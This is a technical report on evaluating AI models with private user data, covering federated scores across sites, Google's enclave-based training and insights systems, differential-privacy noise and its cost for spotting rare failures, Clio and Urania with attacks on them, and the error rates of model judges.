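The sites in the FeTS challenge reported separately, so differences between them were visible. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found that models did well on average across the 32 institutions but performed worse at some of them. The top-ranked model also failed on individual scans despite its good average. Zenk and colleagues concluded that the models may not be robust enough for widespread use unless each institution adapts them. A single total for all the sites would have supported a more optimistic conclusion.

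Language models can have the same problem. In *FedMentor*, Sarwar and Roy Dipta (2025) trained small language models to write supportive replies to posts about mental health. They simulated three data holders, each with a public dataset of social media posts about stress, difficult relationships or general wellbeing. After training, they measured each holder's safe rate, the share of replies that an automatic detector scored below a set level of toxicity.

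In one experiment, the average share of safe replies was 75%, but the three holders' shares were 57%, 79% and 90%. An evaluator who saw only the average would not know that one group of users got an unsafe reply more than 40% of the time. The method adds noise to the model updates that each holder sends, but not to these scores, so the noise doesn't protect the people whose posts were used in the test.

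The safe rates are also uncertain. *FedMentor* lists two experiments with the same model and privacy settings but average safe rates of 97% and 75%, and doesn't explain the difference. Sarwar and Roy Dipta acknowledge that no clinician reviewed the replies and that three datasets are too few to represent real institutions.

Secure totals can give evaluators some information about differences between holders. Each holder could report whether its own error rate was above 10%, and the server could add up the answers. For the three hospitals the total would be one, which would show that the model had a problem at one hospital without identifying hospital C. Wang, Mathews and colleagues (2019) at Google had a related concern in *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization*. They tested models that adapt to each user, and wanted to make sure that adaptation didn't make the model worse for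 some people while helping most of them.

### Google's move from secure aggregation to enclaves

Google used secure aggregation for years to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Each phone calculated a change to the model from what its user had typed, and the server received only the phones' combined changes. In September 2026, Daly and colleagues described the system that replaced this one, in which phones upload encrypted data and training takes place in enclaves.

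Before uploading anything, a phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to process its data. A key service, which also runs in enclaves, gives the decryption key only to those programs and is meant to stop after a set period. Outsiders can read the programs and check that they add the promised noise before releasing a result. Under the old system, a determined user could inspect the software on the phone but could not verify what the server did.

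The old system also missed most phones. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, meaning they were on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged. Only 8.5 million, or 24%, contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task from the server, and 6.5 million received at least one but never finished one, for example because someone unplugged the phone.

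The server needed 6,500 phones for each round of training and was more likely to pick those that were available often or at unpopular times, so the quarter of phones that contributed was not a random sample. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used all of them equally. Phones rarely failed to upload, since encrypting data takes much less work than training a model. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data.

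Collecting the data first also reduces the noise that training needs, because the program can spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight times under the old system. The old system would have needed almost twice as much noise to meet the same privacy target.

In Google's live trial with 3.5 million phones per arm, the new English model matched its predecessor's typing performance with about a third of the privacy budget. It took three weeks to train instead of two months. The trial can't show how much wider participation helped, because the noise and the training schedule also changed. Daly and colleagues don't report results for separate groups of users.

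These results concern training, but the same system can run evaluations. An enclave would remove the restriction to sums, because a program that can read individual records can calculate a median or an exact AUROC. It could also reject an impossible value, such as −19 errors. But users would have to trust the chips' manufacturers, and a flaw in the hardware could expose what they typed, which never leaves the phone with secure aggregation.

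### Who is missing from a federated score

If Google had used the old system to test the Japanese model, the score would have described only the phones that reported. Suppose the model made errors on 5% of words on those phones and 10% on the rest. The reported error rate would be 5%, but the rate across all available phones would be 8.8%. A sample of 8.5 million phones would make the margin of error tiny, but that margin would not account for this difference.

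An evaluator should publish how many data holders were eligible, how many received the task and how many finished it, along with the reasons some did not receive or finish it. The evaluator can also collect separate totals for regions or types of phone and weight them by each group's share of all users. This weighting corrects only for differences that the chosen categories capture, and each extra total gives an attacker another number to subtract when trying to isolate one holder's result.

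Better technology can include more of the available phones, but not the unavailable ones. People who rarely charge their phones near Wi-Fi are missing from both of Google's systems, and Apple's tests left out anyone who had not agreed to share data. MedPerf tests have a similar gap, because a hospital can join only if it has people to label the cases and computers to run the models. Hospitals that lack these may also have different scanners and patients, so a model's score at the participating hospitals may not accurately predict its performance at the others.

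## Scoring outputs on private user data and releasing differentially private totals

Secure aggregation hides each person's number, but it produces an exact total, which can still expose someone. In an example from Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a company reports that in a group of 100 conversations, 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration. It withholds the number for high frustration because so few users showed it, but readers can work out by subtracting that there was one.

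Evaluation results have the same weakness, and readers can also subtract one published total from another, as with the hospitals' error counts. The usual defence is to add enough random noise to hide any one person's effect on the total. This protects the people whose data was used in the test, regardless of any privacy protection used in training the model.

### How much noise a count needs

Suppose the evaluator counts the users who got at least one bad answer. Each user adds at most 1 to the count, however often they use the chatbot. The Laplace mechanism, a standard way to release such a count, publishes the true count plus a random number x with probability density

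(ε/2) × e^(−ε|x|)

The probability density of the noise is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from it. If one person's data raise the true count from 12 to 13, the density at any published value therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the limit differential privacy sets when δ is 0.

The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 1.41 failures when ε is 1. It is the same for 50 users as for a million, so its effect on the failure rate shrinks as the evaluator tests more users. The table assumes that the number of users tested is public. It also shows the ordinary sampling error for a model that fails 5% of users.

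| Users | Measures sharing a total ε of 1 | Standard deviation of the noise | Standard deviation of the sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.14 percentage points | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 1 | 2.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.8 points | 0.7 points |

With 1,000 users and one measure, the noise added for privacy hardly matters, because the sampling error is about five times as large. For a subgroup of 50, the two are about equal. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, while the noise in the rate is inversely proportional to the number itself, so the noise reduces accuracy much more in small tests.

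In the last row, 20 measures of the same people share one privacy budget. As with the 20 queries on training data, each measure gets an ε of 0.05, and the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 28. An evaluator who accepts a δ of 1 in 100,000 can instead use Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of measures. For 20 measures and 1,000 users, this reduces the noise from about 2.8 percentage points to about 1.7.

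The evaluator doesn't have to split the privacy budget between groups that don't overlap. If each user lives in one town, adding or removing a user changes only that town's count, so the evaluator can publish a failure rate for every town at the full ε of 1. But the rates for small towns will be noisy, like the rate for the subgroup of 50.

### Isolated failures

In an ordinary test, one dangerous answer proves that the model can give one. But suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one user in a test of 100,000, and the evaluator publishes the count of dangerous answers with an ε of 1. The published number is 1 plus noise that is typically about as large. If the evaluator treated any number above 2.3 as a sign of failure, a test with no failures would raise a false alarm 5% of the time, and a test with one failure would be flagged only 14% of the time.

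With an ε of 1, no rule, however clever, can detect one person's failure more than e (about 2.7) times as often as it raises a false alarm. With the 2.3 threshold, the evaluator would need five failures to have a 95% chance of noticing them. If 20 measures shared the privacy budget, the evaluator would need more than 90.

Testing the model on more people's data helps detect a recurring failure, since a model that fails one user in 100,000 will fail about ten in a million, but it doesn't help with a failure that happens only once. Differential privacy has to hide these isolated cases, which safety evaluators often look for, because a total that revealed one would also reveal something about the person involved. Even when the count is high enough to notice, the evaluator can't read the conversations to find out what went wrong.

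### Google's provably private insights

In October 2025, Google announced a system that labels private records with a language model and releases only noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe its first use, in Recorder, an app that transcribes speech on Google's Pixel phones. Google wanted to know what people record without reading their transcripts. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, give the technical details. The system works as follows:

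1. **Encrypted upload.** The phone encrypts transcripts from users who have agreed to share data for improving the product. It attaches a published access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use.
2. **Key service.** As in Google's newer system for training Gboard, a key service in an enclave gives decryption keys only to approved programs in other enclaves. It also keeps a record of which data the programs have used, so that they can stop at a set limit. If Google restarted the service to erase this record, it would destroy the keys too.
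3. **Labelling.** Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, reads each upload separately and gives it a label, such as "reminder" or "business meeting".
4. **Contribution limits.** A program limits how many categories each upload can count towards, and how much it can add to each.
5. **Noisy histogram.** The program adds up the labels, adds noise and releases the count for each category. If nobody fixed the list of categories in advance, it leaves out those with too few records.

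The contribution limits are hard to choose because the analyst can't see the data. A low limit discards real information, and a high one requires more noise. The system therefore estimates suitable limits from a random portion of the uploads and makes the histogram from the rest. The estimate also needs noise, because the limit itself can reveal private data. Cheu and colleagues describe an attacker who surrounds Alice's upload with 99 fake ones, chosen so that a limit estimated without noise would reveal whether she contributed to an embarrassing category.

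Lagzdin and Ramage describe Recorder's ε of 1 as applying to each user, while Cheu and colleagues say that the system protects a single upload. The two guarantees are equivalent if each user uploads once. But if ten uploads from one person all count, that person's guarantee weakens to an ε of 10.

The noise hides any one upload's label whatever Google asks Gemma, so Google can change the question without weakening the privacy guarantee, and the access policy does not need to specify the question. Outsiders can use the policy to check that the program added the promised noise, but not what Gemma was asked or whether its labels were right.

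Google has deployed the system to count the topics of Recorder transcripts, which shows how people use the app but not how well it works. Lagzdin and Ramage write that a model judge inside the enclave could also rate Recorder's summaries. That would be an evaluation on real private data, but they report no such results. Slides from a 2026 talk by Tandon, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, still list such rating as future work.

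Computing power seems to be a bigger obstacle than noise. With 100,000 users and one measure, noise at an ε of 1 would change a failure rate by only about 0.001 percentage points. But according to Tandon, the system runs on ordinary processors, handles up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch and has trouble running models with more than 20 billion weights. Rating a summary is harder than naming a topic, and a model with 4 billion weights may not do it well. Google hopes to use larger models once it can run them on faster chips inside enclaves.

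### Urania and Clio

Analysts use Recorder's histogram to answer a question they already have. Anthropic built Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to find patterns across millions of conversations with its Claude models without anyone specifying those patterns in advance (*Clio*, 2024). Google researchers then designed Urania, which does a similar job with a formal privacy guarantee (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025).

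| Stage | Clio | Urania |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise each conversation | A model writes a short description, with instructions to leave out personal details | A model writes a short description, which the system uses only for grouping |
| Group similar conversations | Ordinary clustering | Clustering with added noise |
| Drop small groups | Uses the exact size | Uses a noisy size |
| Describe each group | A model reads a sample of the descriptions | A model reads only the most common keywords, chosen from noisy counts |
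| Final check | Another model rates the result for privacy | The guarantee does not depend on one |

Clio's protection depends partly on models following instructions. In Urania, each sampled conversation can contribute at most five keywords, and the model that writes the published summary never sees a conversation. Urania's differential privacy guarantee therefore holds even if the other models handle personal details badly. But the guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so people who chat often get weaker protection.

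In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) tested both approaches with a membership attack, which had an AUROC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified copy of Clio. Both results are little better than chance, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well either system would resist stronger attacks.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) used a stronger attack on their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset, and played an outsider who could add conversations to the collection. The outsider knew each patient's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. With Claude models running the system, the attack succeeded for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. The attack was much less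 effective with more data. In a collection of 100,000 conversations, a more cautious version in which the outsider knew five symptoms gave an answer for only 2% of patients, but every answer was correct.

Clio's final check, a model that rates privacy, flagged none of the 163 group descriptions from which the researchers had extracted a disease. They also attacked a version of Urania with an ε of 25, which is far too high to guarantee much privacy. The share of the attack's answers that were right fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on which models ran the system. At an ε of 50, it was between 58% and 100%.

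Anthropic had its own test done in 2026, when it let three outside research groups study Claude conversations through the tool. It gave the results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify someone and could not, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic considers planted conversations impractical, because an attacker would not know when Anthropic was collecting data and would have to get past random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study in advance. The Imperial College test doesn't resolve this disagreement, because the specialists worked only from the published results and did not plant any conversations.

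### What the guarantee cost in quality

Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those of the simplified Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. With no noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the loosest private setting, with a total privacy budget of ε = 17, it covered 72%. At the strictest, with a total of 5, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The researchers could not tell which topics had disappeared.

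Model graders nevertheless preferred Urania's summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because common keywords produce short, focused descriptions. But both systems averaged below 1.4 when a model scored the summaries separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Slightly better descriptions of common topics are also of little use to an evaluator looking for a problem that the system has dropped.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) instead measured quality by having a model answer specific questions about a set of conversations, using only what each private system had released. With an ε of 1, the model answered 6% of the questions correctly from Urania's output, 45% from a set of noisy histograms like Recorder's, and 63% from the output of the researchers' own system, also called SHIP. That system starts from the analyst's questions, works out which facts they require and releases an artificial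 table with similar patterns to the real data.

The test favours SHIP, which the researchers designed to answer known questions. Their reference answers also used the same three-level category system as SHIP. Urania is meant for open-ended exploration, and its summaries lacked the details needed to answer the test's questions. This hurt its score more than noise did, since raising its ε to 10 improved the score only to 7%.

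SHIP's method for finding categories also shows why a private system tends to miss new kinds of failure. It adds noise with a standard deviation of σ to the number of records in each possible category, and accepts the category only if the result exceeds

1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − δ) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. If σ is 4 and δ is 1 in 100,000, the threshold is about 18 records. Dividing the same budget among five attributes with three levels of detail each raises the threshold to about 76. A new kind of failure that appeared in 30 conversations would then almost certainly go unnoticed. SHIP partly makes up for this by using a model to suggest categories the data might contain, but these can include only failures that the model can predict.

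Failures that develop over a long conversation are even harder to detect. Chen and colleagues used SHIP to report the order in which users moved between topics, with an ε of 10. It mostly recovered short sequences and missed long ones, because few conversations covered exactly the same topics in the same order.

### Judges that nobody can check

Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. A model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. All the published statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. This is a very strict privacy limit, and it is practical only with a dataset this large.

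The study measured what users asked for, not the quality of Gemini's images. Nobody read the conversations, so the researchers could not check the model's answers about them. They treat the results as a rough guide to which requests are more common. In marketing conversations, for example, requests for humour "did not register", but readers can't tell whether there were none, too few to detect, or some that the model failed to recognise.

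Anthropic had similar trouble in its study with outside researchers. It reports that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are "hard to catch" because no one can read the originals. It removed one question's results because it suspected that the wording had misled the model. If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find fault with each one, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable".

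Errors like these can matter far more than the privacy noise. Let s be the share of bad answers that a judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. An evaluator who knows both can correct the result:

true failure rate ≈ (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of answers, one from each of 1,000 users, and s is 90%. The true failure rate is about 1.1% if f is 2%, and 2.2% if f is 1%. If f is 3%, there may be no failures. An error of one percentage point in f changes the estimate by about eight times the standard deviation of the noise at an ε of 1.

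One way to measure f is to ask some users to let human reviewers read their conversations. If the reviewers found 500 good answers and the judge had flagged 10 of them, f would probably be between 1.0% and 3.6%. The corrected failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 2.3%. With 5,000 good answers and the same share flagged, that range would narrow to roughly 0.6% to 1.6%. But users who agree may avoid sensitive subjects, and the judge may make different mistakes on the conversations of those who refuse.

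Anthropic had the outside groups try their questions on public WildChat conversations, which are easier to get, before running them on private ones. Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Comparing a model's answers with known ones can also help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wanted Claude to estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, so it compared Claude's estimates with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, but that alone doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, since estimates that were always double the real times would also be perfectly correlated with them.

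Trial runs on public data are more important when the private results carry a formal privacy guarantee. Anthropic's staff often refine a question over several weeks by running it repeatedly, but with differential privacy, every trial on the same private records uses part of the privacy budget. In an example policy from Cheu and colleagues, each upload can contribute to only one calculation, so a second attempt would require new uploads.

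Anyone who publishes a private score could also publish the judge's error rates and explain how they measured them and on whose conversations. Where possible, they should report the rates separately for each language and subject. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers in English but 6% in Bengali, a model that is equally good in both languages will appear to fail Bengali speakers more often.

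An evaluator can learn something about a judge's errors from the private records by running a second judge in the enclave and releasing a noisy count of disagreements. If the two judges disagree on 4% of yes-or-no labels, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 2%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two models can make the same mistake.
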